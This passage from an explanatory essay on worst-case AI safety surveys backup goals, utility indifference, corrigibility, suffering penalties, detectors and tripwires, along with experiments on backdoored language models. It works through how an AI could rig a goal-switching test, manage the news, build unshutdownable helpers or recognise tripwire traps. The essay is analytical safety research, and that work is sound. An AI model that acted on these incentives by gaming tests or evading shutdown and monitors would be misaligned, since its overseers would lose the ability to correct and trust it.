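Gloor noted that every decent person wants to avoid the worst failures, but that doesn't make the work a priority for everyone. For a downside-focused person, nothing is more valuable than reducing the probability of these failures from very small to extremely small. Others may prefer to move on once they have dealt with the obvious dangers.

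### Solving the worst problems first

Differential progress means advancing some kinds of research ahead of others. In 2013, Tomasik applied this idea to reducing suffering. Gloor's advice to start with the problems behind the worst near misses applies the same idea to AI safety. Working on those problems first is meant to make later progress unlikely to produce such a near miss.

A toy model shows why the order might matter. Let p be the chance that the builders get an AI to care about roughly the right beings, and r the chance that they also get the details of those beings' welfare right. The chance of a near miss is then

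p × (1 − r)

Suppose the chances p and r both start at 0.2, so that the risk of a near miss is 0.16, and that research will eventually raise p to 0.6 and r to 0.8. If p rises first, the risk climbs to 0.48 before it falls to 0.12. If r rises first, the risk drops to 0.04 and then rises to the same 0.12. Nobody knows when the first superintelligence will arrive, so raising r first is safer because it keeps the risk lower along the way. These numbers are invented, and most near misses might be fairly mild.

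Gloor proposed comparing the main approaches to alignment by how bad the outcome would be if each failed at its weakest point. For example, he asked whether writing down an AI's goal explicitly was more likely to go badly wrong than telling the AI to work out what people would want after long reflection, which philosophers call indirect normativity. He did not answer this question. He also asked whether corrigibility, the willingness of an AI to let people correct it or shut it down, would reduce s-risks, and recommended looking for failures that nobody had yet anticipated.

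This is difficult because researchers would need to know which problems lead to the worst near misses before solving them, and would need some influence over the order in which everyone else works. A small group can publish a solution early, but it can't stop other teams from making progress on p. The Center on Long-Term Risk still lists AI designs that reduce near-miss risks among its more robust options, reasoning that narrowly targeted work has fewer unintended effects on the future and so is less likely to backfire.

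### Choosing which kind of AI to make safer

Gloor also suggested directing effort by choosing among the possible ways to build superintelligence. Ordinary safety researchers need an approach that is likely to work and that lets people control the resulting AI's values, so an approach where control looks too hard is probably not worth their effort. Gloor thought suffering reducers need only enough control to avoid the outcomes with the most suffering, so they could concentrate on whichever approach was most likely to produce superintelligence.

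He also suggested working on the approach whose failures would be worst, which may not be the same one. In an invented example, one approach has a 60 per cent chance of producing the first superintelligence and its failures have a severity of 10, while another has a 10 per cent chance and a severity of 100. If both are equally likely to fail, the second accounts for more expected suffering, by a ratio of 10 to 6. A researcher would still have to consider which approach is easier to make safer.

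Reinforcement learning was his main example. An AI that pursues only its reward signal, rather than some state of the world, is more likely to seize control of that signal, which researchers call wireheading. Gloor had classed such AIs with the paperclip protector. A clever enough one might wait until it had taken over before tampering with the signal.

He therefore thought safety work on reinforcement learning might be especially promising and suggested studying how to give such systems better goals and how to interrupt them safely. Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau had just published a paper on safe interruption. The recommendation depends on the claim that easily satisfied AIs cause more suffering than insatiable ones, which holds only under narrow conditions. If the claim is wrong, this reason for prioritizing reinforcement learning no longer applies, though reinforcement learning may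 still deserve work because it is likely to succeed.

The other example involved whole brain emulation, the technology that would produce brain uploads. If it comes before other forms of advanced AI, neuroscience will be very advanced, and later AIs will be more likely to imitate the brain. Such AIs might have human-like values, including bad ones, and might be more prone to near misses. Gloor thought this was a promising area for safety work but noted a reason to leave it for later. If superintelligence arrives soon, it will probably not come through brain emulation, and people preparing for an early arrival have less time to prepare.

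All of Gloor's suggestions came with the caveat that safety researchers must not speed up AI development, either in general or in the hard-to-control approaches they are studying. This is difficult to follow in reinforcement learning. A method for stopping a learning system without spoiling its training would also make the system more useful to a company, which might then build more of them. Gloor gave no way of estimating when this side effect would outweigh the benefit.

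### Whether alignment work already does the job

Baumann doubted that ordinary alignment research makes separate work on s-risks unnecessary. He accepted that an aligned AI might be less likely to cause an s-risk than an unaligned one, but he thought it would be a "striking coincidence" if alignment work were also the most effective way to reduce s-risks.

A reader replied that methods for aligning an AI might be as general as algorithms for search and sorting. Google uses the same algorithms for searches as different as finding pages about the Comic Sans typeface and answering a question about hiring two private investigators to follow each other. A program that sorts numbers needs only trivial changes to sort words. If alignment methods are just as general, anyone worried about s-risks should simply help to develop them.

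Gloor agreed in the comments that the coincidence was not obvious. He accepted that someone who expects most of the harm to come from misaligned AI should work on the top priorities in alignment. But he thought the worst failures would arise only because people had tried to align AI and partly succeeded, so he found it very unlikely that alignment research overlapped completely with the research that reduces s-risks. By then he had largely given up his 2016 proposals. He favoured research on bargaining and threats, and on using AI for a decisive protective task before anyone tries to specify human values in full.

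The next respondent agreed that one could in principle align an AI with the goal of reducing s-risks, which would make the two fields identical, though in practice people will choose human values or some economic goal. They doubted that the worst outcomes require an attempt at alignment, since a completely misaligned AI might cause suffering as a by-product or fight with aligned AIs. Even if the first alignment efforts made near misses possible, further efforts might make them more or less likely.

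The search comparison works best for general tools, such as a reliable method of getting any chosen goal into a machine, and less well for rare errors. A search engine can fail on one query in a million and still be excellent, because the user notices and tries again. An alignment method with the same failure rate could be unacceptable to someone who thinks the rare failure would account for most of the suffering. The case for separate work therefore depends on how bad near misses are and on how alignment research changes their probability.

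### An example with invented numbers

Let suffering be 1 if the first superintelligence is aligned, 1,000 if it is a near miss and 10 if it is a plain failure, with goals unrelated to human values. If a, n and f are the probabilities of these outcomes, expected suffering is

1 × a + 1,000 × n + 10 × f

The table compares a starting point with the results of three possible changes. Every input is invented.

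| Situation | Aligned | Near miss | Plain failure | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 17.2 |
| Alignment work moves 5 points from failure to success | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 16.75 |
| The same work also raises the risk of a near miss | 0.35 | 0.015 | 0.635 | 21.7 |
| Near misses become half as severe, with no other change | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 12.2 |

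At the starting point, near misses have a 1 per cent chance of happening but account for 10 of the 17.2 units. Raising the chance of success by 5 points removes only 0.45 units. That gain disappears if the same work raises the chance of a near miss from 1 per cent to just over 1.045 per cent, a change too small for any forecaster to detect. Halving the severity of near misses removes 5 units. To match that by turning plain failures into successes, alignment researchers would need to raise the chance of success from 30 to about 86 per cent.

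Different inputs can change which work should take priority. If near misses had a severity of 50 instead of 1,000, halving it would save 0.25 units, less than the 0.45 from the successful alignment work. With the other figures unchanged, the two kinds of work are equally good when a near miss is nine times as bad as a plain failure. The calculation also leaves out how hard each kind of work is, and halving the severity of near misses might be far harder than making alignment 5 percentage points more likely.

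Nobody knows any of the three severities or three probabilities, how much a year of research would change them, or even whether alignment research makes near misses more or less likely. When a reader of Gloor's 2018 essay asked whether anyone had attached even rough probabilities to its map of possible futures, Gloor replied that he hadn't done so in any principled way. He thought very good outcomes were much more likely than very bad ones, because a future civilisation would deliberately aim for good outcomes. But he also thought that strongly suffering-focused people would act on quite low probabilities, so their disagreements with others would rarely depend on these numbers.

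### Priorities when the numbers are unknown

In the 2018 essay, Gloor judged alignment work to be probably positive for downside-focused people, though its results could vary widely. He expected it to be roughly neutral or slightly positive if done with little thought for the worst failures, and strongly positive if done with great care to avoid them. He thought most flawed attempts would cause no more suffering than an ordinary unaligned AI, but a few could be exceptionally bad. An AI that shares human values also gives hostile AIs a reason to threaten those values, a danger that wouldn't exist if no AI cared about them.

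His recommendations favoured methods that leave time to notice mistakes. A corrigible AI gives people more time to find a flaw. An AI guided by what a human overseer would decide after thinking for a very long time should make fewer bad decisions than one guided by the overseer's immediate reactions. Builders could also start with a limited system that stabilises the world and prevents arms races, and postpone trying to give an AI a full account of human values.

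Many alignment researchers would choose these methods for their own reasons, and Gloor expected a lot of overlap. He made an exception for when the field believes it has little time left. Researchers might then accept a somewhat higher risk of a terrible near miss for a better chance of success, a trade that downside-focused people would refuse.

Baumann also gave very high priority to AI policy, because careful and cooperative development would be good from every moral perspective. He mentioned international cooperation and advocacy for better values too, and said it was unclear whether technical work was more valuable than these.

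Gloor thought preventing other catastrophes was less promising from a purely downside-focused perspective. A misaligned superintelligence would probably settle space itself, so stopping it may also prevent an s-risk, whereas a pandemic or nuclear war would set technology back. He guessed that such a disaster had an 80 to 93 per cent chance of delaying space settlement rather than preventing it, and that averting all such disasters would make settlement 10 to 20 per cent more likely. A more stable world might handle settlement better, but he tentatively doubted that this would make up for the added risk. He still insisted that downside-focused people should not increase the risk of extinction, and should look for ways of reducing suffering that others can accept.

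Some effective altruists proposed the simpler plan of making sure humanity survives and letting wiser descendants decide how much weight suffering deserves. Gloor objected that this plan protects against suffering only in futures where careful and compassionate people end up in control, and that those people will already have avoided most of the bad outcomes. He expected most future suffering to come from cases where something goes wrong before such people are in charge. He accepted that later generations will know more, and that this is a real, though not overwhelming, reason to keep humanity alive.

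## Giving an AI a backup goal

Gloor suggested building an AI's goal in layers, so that a simpler, less ambitious goal takes over if the top layer doesn't meet certain safety criteria. For example, an AI meant to fill the galaxy with happy people might fall back on protecting the people already on Earth and building nothing in space. Gloor expected safety nets to be easiest to introduce where the danger is a near miss, because people trying to align an AI already know they might fail.

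Oesterheld developed the suggestion in a note, "Backup utility functions as a fail-safe AI technique". The publication list in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* does not list the note under 2016 or 2017, but Baumann's *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* summarises it. Neither Gloor nor Baumann gave a formula, though a simple one fits both descriptions.

### Two goals in one utility function

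The obvious design keeps the backup outside the AI's goal. The AI pursues a main goal, U1, and engineers hold a switch that replaces U1 with a backup goal, U2. But the AI will usually achieve less of U1 once it pursues U2, so it has a reason to disable the switch. A 2011 forum discussion, *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?*, gives the example of a paperclip maximizer with a built-in limit of 10,000 paperclips a day. The machine could delete the rule or build other paperclip maximizers that lack it.

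Baumann's summary describes a different design, in which both goals are conditional parts of a single utility function. Let h stand for a complete history of the world, and let T(h) be 1 if the main goal passes a test in that history and 0 if it fails:

U(h) = U1(h) if T(h) = 1

U(h) = U2(h) if T(h) = 0

Once the main goal has failed, the AI has no reason to delete the second line so that it can go back to pursuing U1. It would judge that plan by its current utility function, which scores every history with a failed test by U2, so success at U1 would add nothing to the plan's score.

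It can still influence which line applies. Its expected score for an action a is

score(a) = P(pass | a) · E[U1 | pass, a] + P(fail | a) · E[U2 | fail, a]

where E is the average over possible histories, weighted by their probabilities. The AI can raise this score by getting better at either goal, but also by changing the probability of passing. Baumann wrote only that a single function "might avoid" the incentive to resist changes, and the caution was justified. The design protects the backup goal from deletion but leaves the test open to manipulation.

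### Designing the test

Gloor thought it would be difficult to ensure that the backup takes over in the right circumstances, and Baumann left open how to tell whether a utility function has failed. If an AI's main goal is to create happy minds, for example, inspectors could read the goal's code before anyone starts the AI, but they may miss the same dangerous loopholes that its programmers missed. They could study the AI's plans, if they can understand them. They could also wait for results, which are more informative but may already include miserable minds.

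Even good inspection results leave a lot of room for error when the number of minds is astronomical. Suppose the inspectors examine 3,000 randomly chosen minds from the first batch and find none miserable. They can then be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 minds of that kind are miserable. If the AI goes on to create 10^20 of them, up to about 10^17 could still be miserable.

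It also matters who runs the test. A very capable AI might persuade or deceive human inspectors. A separate program might be harder to persuade, but it would need a technical definition of suffering, or at least a reliable sign of it. The AI itself has the best information about its plans, but also the most to gain from a false report.

If the test is run early, people can still check the result and act on it. But an AI that understands the test can behave well until the test is over, and some errors appear only when the AI has more power. Repeated testing would catch more of these errors but give a stronger AI more chances to interfere.

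The wording of T also matters. If T means that a certain file contains the word "pass", the AI can satisfy it by editing the file. Requiring well-informed inspectors to freely approve of the main goal would prevent this, but the designers would then have to define "well-informed" and "freely" for a machine, which may be almost as hard as defining human welfare.

A missing verdict should probably count as a failure, just as a loss of air pressure applies a train's brakes. The AI then gains nothing by preventing the test. However, a broken instrument or an inspector's death could disable an AI whose main goal was sound.

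### Choosing the second goal

Baumann thought that the backup goal, U2, should be cautious rather than ambitious and focus more on preventing the worst outcomes. U2 takes over if the main goal fails, so it shouldn't be a copy of that goal. If the same people write down the same theory of happiness twice, they will probably make the same mistake twice. A backup goal under which the AI creates no new minds avoids mistakes about the welfare of such minds.

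Baumann's example was a risk-averse U2, which would make compromise with other agents more attractive than conflict. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* gives the basic arithmetic for an AI considering rebellion. If its utility rises in proportion to its resources, it values a 50 per cent chance of controlling the universe as much as half the universe for certain, so people would have to offer it more than half to dissuade it from a rebellion with those odds.

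Now suppose that utility rises more slowly as resources grow. If an AI's utility is the square root of its share of the universe, it prefers any certain share above 25 per cent to the same gamble. If its utility levels off very quickly, as with

u(x) = x / (x + 0.01)

where x is the share, about 1 per cent is enough. Such an AI would be much cheaper to bargain with.

An AI with a modest backup goal, such as keeping Earth safe, could still have spare resources to run painful simulations, like Gloor's paperclip protector. The backup goal, U2, would have to restrict what the AI builds as well as what it aims for, perhaps by subtracting points for every new computer. Such a penalty is easier to specify than human welfare, but the AI might avoid it by persuading someone else to build the computers.

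Baumann accepted that a backup goal could be "safer yet suboptimal". A risk-averse U2 might pass up good chances to reduce suffering, which would make it suboptimal even for someone who mainly wants to reduce suffering.

### Agreeing on when to use it

Gloor's other difficulty was finding safety criteria that people with different values could all accept. Any realistic test will miss some faulty goals and reject some sound ones, and people will disagree about which mistake is worse.

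In this invented example, the main goal has a 90 per cent chance of being sound and a 10 per cent chance of being faulty. Suffering is 1 if the AI pursues a sound main goal, 1,000 if it pursues a faulty one, and 5 if the backup takes over.

| Test | Faulty goals caught | Sound goals rejected | Expected suffering | Chance of the intended good future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100.9 | 90% |
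| Lenient | 80% | 5% | 21.5 | 85.5% |
| Strict | 95% | 30% | 7.5 | 63% |

Introducing the lenient test removes about 79 units of expected suffering and lowers the chance of a good future by 4.5 percentage points. Almost everyone might accept that trade. Replacing the lenient test with the strict one removes another 14 units but lowers the chance of a good future by 22.5 points. Someone with a suffering-focused view may still want the strict test, while a classical utilitarian who hopes for a vast and happy civilisation will probably reject it.

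One possible compromise is to test only for outcomes that nearly every moral view rejects, such as huge numbers of minds in agony. Another is to make the backup temporary, so that the AI would stop expanding while people repaired the main goal. A false alarm would then cause a delay instead of the loss of the whole future. But the AI would have to let people change its goal, and the single utility function was supposed to make that unnecessary.

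### Why the AI would cheat

Suppose the AI can score 100 under U1 but only 10 under U2, and that manipulating the test lowers its score by 5. If it expects to fail the test, it can score 95 by manipulating it but only 10 by taking it honestly.

An AI that will probably pass may cheat too. If its chance of passing honestly is p, its expected score without cheating is

100p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 90p

This is less than 95 whenever p is below about 0.944, so an AI that is 94 per cent sure of passing would still prefer to fix the result.

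Even close guarding of the test may not deter an AI from cheating. Suppose guards catch nine attempts in ten, and an AI they catch has to pursue U2, with its utility still reduced by 5 for the attempt. An AI that is certain to fail an honest test then expects 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 5 = 14 from cheating, which is more than the 10 it would get by taking the test honestly. With these numbers, the guards would have to catch more than 94 per cent of attempts to deter an AI that may be far more intelligent than they are.

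The designers could instead compensate the AI for losing its main goal by adding 90 to U2. An AI that fails honestly then gets 100 and one that cheats gets 95, so it no longer has a motive to cheat. The addition doesn't change what the AI does after failing, because adding the same number to every outcome under U2 leaves their ranking unchanged.

If the amount is below 85, the AI still gains by cheating to pass. If it is above 95, an AI with a good main goal would gain by failing on purpose, assuming that this also loses it 5. If manipulation in either direction loses the AI nothing, only exactly 90 works.

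### Utility indifference and its weaknesses

This kind of compensation goes back to "utility indifference", which Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed in 2010. It adds a correction to an AI's utility function so that the AI's expected score is the same whether or not a particular event happens. The AI then has no reason to try to cause or prevent the event, such as a shutdown, a change of goal or a failed test.

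A fixed correction soon goes out of date. If the AI invents a technology that raises the best score under U1 from 100 to 1,000, cheating is worth 995 and honest failure still only 100. If U1 has no upper limit, no fixed amount is always enough. The designers could have the AI recalculate the compensation from its current expectations:

compensation(a) = E[U1 | pass, a] − E[U2 | fail, a]

Adding this to the failing branch of the earlier formula has an odd effect. The two U2 terms cancel, which leaves

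score(a) = E[U1 | pass, a]

Before the verdict, the AI therefore ignores how well things would go under U2. Suppose it could build helper machines that pursue U1 whatever the verdict. If the main goal failed, they would wreck whatever the backup was supposed to protect, and the expected value of U2 would fall from 10 to −1,000. The compensation would rise from 90 to 1,100, keeping the AI's score at 100, so the AI would build the helpers if they were even slightly useful for U1.

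Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Armstrong discussed this weakness in a 2015 paper on corrigibility, where the concern was shutdown. They pointed out that an indifferent agent has no incentive to keep its own off switch working or to make sure that the machines it builds will also shut down.

They also described a problem they called managing the news. Suppose U1 is equally likely to turn out to be worth 100 or 20, so its expected value is 60. The AI arranges to pass the test if U1 will be worth 100 and fail if it will be worth 20. The expected value of U1 given a pass is now 100, and the compensation raises the AI's score for failing to 100 as well. The AI's expected score has risen by 40, although its real prospects under U1 are no better, so it would accept a loss of almost 40 to rig the test.

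The usual answer is to base the compensation on what would happen if someone forced the verdict to be a pass or a failure, rather than on what a pass is evidence of. This method removes the gain from selective failure, but it requires the AI to have a reliable way to reason about hypothetical events, and it still gives the AI no reason to avoid building the helper machines.

### Other ways to remove the motive

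Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, designed a safety layer for utility-maximising agents, however advanced they are. The layer counteracts their incentive to stop authorised people from changing their goals. He developed a detailed model of agents that can reason about preserving their own utility functions and used it to prove that the layer works. The proof covers only agents and environments that match the model.

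Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposed a different approach: training agents to have preferences only between possible futures of the same length, where length means the time until shutdown. Such an agent might prefer making five tools to making three before a shutdown on Tuesday, but have no preference between shutdown on Tuesday and shutdown on Friday. Thornley proved that this property, together with some other conditions, makes the agent ignore how likely each length is when it maximises expected utility. It would then have no reason to give up anything to delay shutdown.

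A similar structure might suit a backup goal. Suppose the AI always gives weights of one half to passing and failing, whatever their real probabilities. Before any tampering, its score is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55. Changing the verdict would take 5 points off, leaving 50. Building the helper machines would lower the score to −450, so what happens if it fails does affect this AI's choices. It could still gain by failing only when it gets bad news, so designers would have to deal with that loophole separately. It's also unclear whether training can produce such preferences in an AI powerful enough to need them.

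*The Off-Switch Game* considers an AI that is uncertain what people want. Suppose an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 100 to them and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −200. Acting without permission has an expected value of −20. If a well-informed person can switch the AI off in the bad case, that case is worth 0 instead, and the expected value rises to 60. The AI benefits from leaving the switch alone because the person's decision gives it information about its objective.

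Under this approach, a failed test would be evidence that U1 is wrong. But the benefit shrinks as the AI becomes more certain, and disappears if it is completely certain. Builders want a backup goal because they may have misspecified what the AI should care about. The same mistake could affect how the AI learns from people, which may lead it to draw the wrong conclusion from a failed test.

### Failures that a backup goal would not catch

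Even with a perfect test and a well-chosen U2, switching goals wouldn't fix the bad priors, ontology or decision theory behind some of Gloor's near misses. An AI that gives in too easily to threats, for example, would probably do so under either goal.

If such errors in reasoning caused half of the expected suffering, even a flawless backup could prevent at most the other half. The backup also doesn't help when others threaten a fully aligned AI, because the AI's main goal has passed the test and so the backup stays inactive. Surrogate goals address this danger. Teams that take no precautions probably won't give their AI a backup goal either. For these teams, Gloor suggested dummy goals, which are harmless goals to use during research.

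Baumann also stated that he was assuming advanced AI will be a general agent based on a utility function, which limits the whole proposal. Current language models don't fit that description, but researchers can still ask whether training could make a model's bad behaviour less harmful without eliminating it.

### Training language models to fail less severely

Stastny, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, presented such an experiment in a talk that the research organisation FAR.AI dated 4 February 2025. He suspected that parts of a misaligned model's goals might be easy to change even if the model as a whole resisted correction. A model that behaves well in training only to gain power later may not need a fixed plan for using that power. The parts of the model that produce good behaviour may also overlap with those that produce bad behaviour, so training can affect both.

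He and his colleagues first created the failure on purpose. They trained a model to refuse harmful requests normally but help with them when a hidden trigger appeared. Then they gave it safety training without the trigger. For harmful requests, the training examples ranked refusal best, a useless or misleading answer second, and a useful answer worst. Other examples taught the model to keep helping with harmless requests. Each stage used about 3,000 to 5,000 examples.

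The team tested Llama-3 8B, Mistral Small and Qwen 2.5 32B, models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. Another language model scored the answers for usefulness. After the first stage, answers to harmful requests scored about 7.5 out of 10 when the trigger was present. Ordinary safety training, which only taught the models to prefer refusal to harmful help, barely changed this score. Training with the middle option greatly reduced the number of highly harmful answers, though some remained. Stastny gave few exact effect sizes in the talk.

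The models still complied about as often when they saw the trigger, but their answers were mostly useless. This is close to what a fail-safe measure should do, because the failure still happens but causes less harm. Stastny also reported a noticeable effect on some tricks for getting around a model's refusals, and no large drop in performance on two standard benchmarks.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, suggested testing whether the second stage had merely confused the models, using a comparison in which the middle option was a refusal in German. At first this removed much of the bad behaviour, apparently because the team had used the same stock sentence for every English refusal, which made German ones very surprising. Surprising examples can disrupt a model's earlier training in many unrelated ways. After the team replaced the stock sentence with more natural refusals, the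 German version still did better than ordinary safety training, but the three-way ranking did better than both.

The method made the models somewhat more willing to comply with harmful requests in general, though their answers were rarely useful. Stastny thought a company should test the method thoroughly for this side effect before adopting it. The team hadn't compared the method with standard techniques for removing hidden triggers, or checked whether reinstalling the trigger would bring back the useful harmful answers. Stastny hadn't decided whether the result supported backup plans or only showed that a little alignment was possible.

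Unlike a backup goal, the experiment had no test T that switched the model from one goal to another. Instead, training built a ranking of responses into the whole model. The failure was artificial, and the researchers didn't have to overcome an AI that was trying to protect its goals. They measured whether answers to dangerous questions were useful, which provides little evidence about how much suffering an AI would cause if it controlled vast resources. The result is some evidence that training can make a model's failures less severe, but the experiment didn't test the incentive problem that makes backup goals difficult.

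### Related work up to 2026

A 2026 paper, *Training with Honeypots*, tested a similar idea against attacks on language models. The aim is for a model to produce honeypots instead of dangerous instructions when its defences fail. Honeypots are answers that automated judges often mark as harmful but that have little practical use. The researchers found that shaping how models fail could reduce both the number of harmful failures and the damage they might do. This supports the general approach in Stastny's experiment, though again for misuse by people and not for an AI with goals of its own.

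In 2023, Nicolas Macé, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk asked how developers could make AIs less likely to be spiteful even if alignment fails. Work on what the Center calls model personas gives a reason for caution about all such training. Jan Betley and colleagues, including the Center's Niels Warncke, trained models to write insecure computer code without telling the user. The models then behaved badly on unrelated subjects, some of them in as many as half of cases. Models trained on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class did not show this effect.

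The Center's *Research* also describes a test in which GPT-4.1 was trained only to express unpopular tastes in things like music and architecture. It then gave misaligned answers to an average of 15.9 per cent of the test questions. So small and apparently harmless changes to a model's training can affect its behaviour elsewhere. A method that rewards misleading answers to dangerous questions might also make a model misleading in other situations, and general benchmarks might not reveal the change.

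The choice of what to preserve after a failure also matters. *A Plan ‘B’ for AI safety* describes fine-tuning a small Llama model to place more value on biology, in the hope that a misaligned successor would preserve living systems. It calls the training a "low-cost insurance policy", which may be fair for someone who mainly wants life to survive. But it also expects such an AI to be more motivated to use and study biological systems for its own purposes. If the AI studied them by running detailed simulations of animals, it could cause more suffering than an AI with no interest in biology.

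## Adding constraints, tripwires and harmless test goals

A research team that takes no safety precautions is unlikely to install a backup goal. Gloor proposed that such teams use "dummy goals" in their early experiments. If an AI unexpectedly became superintelligent during a test, it would then pursue a comparatively harmless goal.

### Dummy goals and benign test environments

A dummy goal has to meet three conditions. It must be easy to program. It must be interesting, meaning that researchers can easily set problems for an AI with this goal and so track its progress towards general intelligence. It must also lead to a decent outcome in the unlikely event of a hard takeoff. Gloor did not name a goal that meets all three conditions.

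Interesting goals are hard to make harmless. Finding mathematical proofs is a useful test because a program to check them is fairly easy to write and mathematics has problems at every level of difficulty. But an escaped AI with the goal of finding as many proofs as possible would fill its territory with computers searching for them, and that search may be the kind of complicated thinking that could involve suffering. Stacking identical steel blocks needs simpler machinery, but soon stops being a useful test of intelligence. Solving a single maze has the same problem as the paperclip protector, because once the AI has finished, it can spend nearly all its resources on checking and defending its success.

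In *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, Baumann applies the idea to the test environment as well as the goal. He thought it particularly dangerous for an untested AI to model other minds, because a detailed enough model might itself suffer and an AI that understands what others care about can extort them. He therefore suggested designing tests in which an unsafe AI would not model other minds at all, if possible.

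He recognised that the environment must also be complex enough to reveal what an advanced AI can do. An AI could design bridges without knowing much about people, but it would need that knowledge to negotiate, teach or play poker. These tasks are also the most likely to show whether it deceives or threatens others, so a team that leaves them out learns little about the behaviour it has most reason to fear. The team could start with bridge design and add tasks involving people later, but this would only delay the dangerous test.

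Kumar and Garrabrant, of DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave similar advice to the wider field in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), urging caution about AI designs that rely on models of humans. An AI that has never learned much about people is less likely to manipulate them. But people can hardly supervise an AI's thinking closely without the AI learning something about them.

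### Rules and penalties against causing suffering

The rest of Baumann's list mostly concerns constraints that could stay in place after testing. He described most of the ideas on the list as variations on existing ones, and took credit only for collecting them, relating them to s-risks and outlining further research. He also warned that many of them, perhaps all, might prove infeasible, since nobody knew when advanced AI would arrive or how it would work. Gloor later said he disliked many of them.

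The most direct constraint is a fixed rule against creating large amounts of suffering. A softer version subtracts a penalty from the AI's score:

U = G − λS

Here G is how well the AI achieves its main goal, S is the amount of suffering it causes, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the AI gets one point per paperclip and loses a million points per miserable mind. It would then lose 10^22 points for a project with 10^16 miserable workers, but would still go ahead if the workers added more than 10^22 paperclips. Raising λ only raises the number of paperclips needed. If G has no upper limit, a large enough gain can always outweigh a finite penalty, and Baumann concluded that the penalty would have to be infinitely strong to work reliably.

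Almost every action has some tiny chance of causing suffering, so an AI with an infinite penalty for causing suffering would put all its effort into lowering that chance and none into its main goal.

Baumann thought penalties were more promising if the main goal is bounded. Suppose G can only range from 0 to 1 and the AI loses 2 points if it causes any suffering at all. It will never do something it is certain will cause suffering, but it will accept a 10 per cent risk of causing suffering for any gain above 0.2. To deter it from taking a one-in-a-million risk for the whole of G, the penalty would have to be at least a million. A flat penalty also gives the AI no reason to avoid causing more suffering once it has caused some. As an alternative, Baumann mentioned a "moral parliament", in which different values have votes and the anti-suffering faction holds a large share, maybe a majority.

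Choosing the size of a penalty has also proved difficult in experiments with far simpler systems. In *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers penalised an agent that controls data traffic for raising its sending rate too many times in a row. The agent broke this constraint when the penalty was below 2 points, but penalties of 10 or more disrupted its learning of the main task.

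Penalties can work well when a program can check for the forbidden act. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained a small language model to carry out tasks on a computer and penalised destructive commands, such as deleting a whole directory. Violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per task attempt, with no clear change in the success rate, which was only about 10 per cent either way. In a separate test with a penalty but no reward for finishing the task, success fell to zero in every run, because an agent can avoid every penalty by doing nothing. Checking whether a command deletes files is easy, but nobody knows how to write a program that checks whether a computation suffers.

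### Detecting suffering

In *Training neural networks to detect suffering*, Baumann considered training a network on images that people had labelled "suffering" (such as war atrocities and factory farms) or "no suffering" (such as a library). The network could then monitor an AI's output, its predictions of the future or even its internal reasoning, and shut the AI down if necessary.

He thought the naive version was bound to fail, because the network would learn what suffering looks like in photographs and miss digital minds. Researchers at Cambridge had built an AI system that assesses pain in sheep. Vets can check its results by examining the sheep, but nobody can check results for a worker program that way.

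An operational definition would have to specify which physical processes count as minds, including programs unlike any animal, and which measurable features make their states bad. Because Baumann's rule concerned large amounts of suffering, it would also need a way to compare and add up the suffering of different minds. The AI would have to apply all this to its own plans, before those minds exist. Baumann suspected that a definition both comprehensive and easy to implement was difficult, if not impossible, to find. He still considered suffering simpler than the whole range of human values, so he thought detectors were more promising for this purpose than for alignment. Six years after Gloor's report, Hobbhahn and Kirchner (2022) reviewed possible evidence of suffering in neural networks in *What are the Red Flags for Neural Network Suffering?* and found that understanding of the subject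 was still very limited.

One possible shortcut is to infer suffering from behaviour, since something an agent struggles to prevent may well be bad for it. Tomasik pointed out that an AI could get around this test by removing the agent's ability to struggle. Baumann agreed that a better test was whether the agent would struggle if it could, but that test requires the AI to answer a hypothetical question about a mind it designed.

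A reader of the institute's copy of *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* proposed a "right-to-exit" as a simpler safeguard that a large coalition might support. The reader didn't define the term, and someone asked in reply what it meant. If it means that any mind may end its own existence, the AI wouldn't need a theory of suffering, because each mind would judge its own condition. But an AI that can remove a mind's ability to struggle can probably also remove its wish to end its existence.

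Even a good detector could fail against an AI that searches through many plans. Suppose the detector misses one harmful plan in 1,000. If the AI considers a million harmful plans, about 1,000 will get past the detector, and the AI can choose whichever best serves its goal.

Baumann also suggested making the AI ask for human approval whenever a plan has features that often accompany suffering, such as the creation of new sentient beings. A cruder warning sign, such as starting any very large computation, would be easier to check but would produce so many requests that people might start approving them without reading them.

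All these measures interfere with the AI's main goal, so by default it would have an incentive to remove them. A penalty inside the utility function is as protected against deletion as a backup goal, but a separate detector has no such protection. Baumann wanted the first line of defence to be an AI with no incentive to remove its constraints, but admitted that nobody had a rigorous way to build one.

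### Tripwires and adversarial review

A tripwire shuts down or destroys an AI as soon as it starts to behave dangerously. Baumann took the idea from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Designers give the AI an apparent chance to gain something by forbidden means, and taking it triggers the tripwire. For s-risks, Baumann suggested tempting the AI with a large gain that would create vast suffering as a side effect, or with a chance to gain power through extortion.

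He called the approach "rather flaky", because a superintelligent AI might recognise any trap humans could design. Passing the test is therefore weaker evidence of safety when the AI is cleverer. Suppose that half of all AIs are dangerous, that safe ones always pass, and that dangerous ones pass only if they recognise the trap. If dangerous AIs recognise it 10 per cent of the time, an AI that passes has about a 9 per cent chance of being dangerous. If they recognise it 90 per cent of the time, the chance is 47 per cent, barely below the 50 per cent before the test.

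Following a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, Baumann suggested using a capable AI to search for situations in which a new one might cause an s-risk. Developers could use any situations it finds in further training, and a search that finds none is some evidence of safety. Baumann noted that this works best when the searching AI is more capable than the new one, so it helps least with the most capable system in existence.

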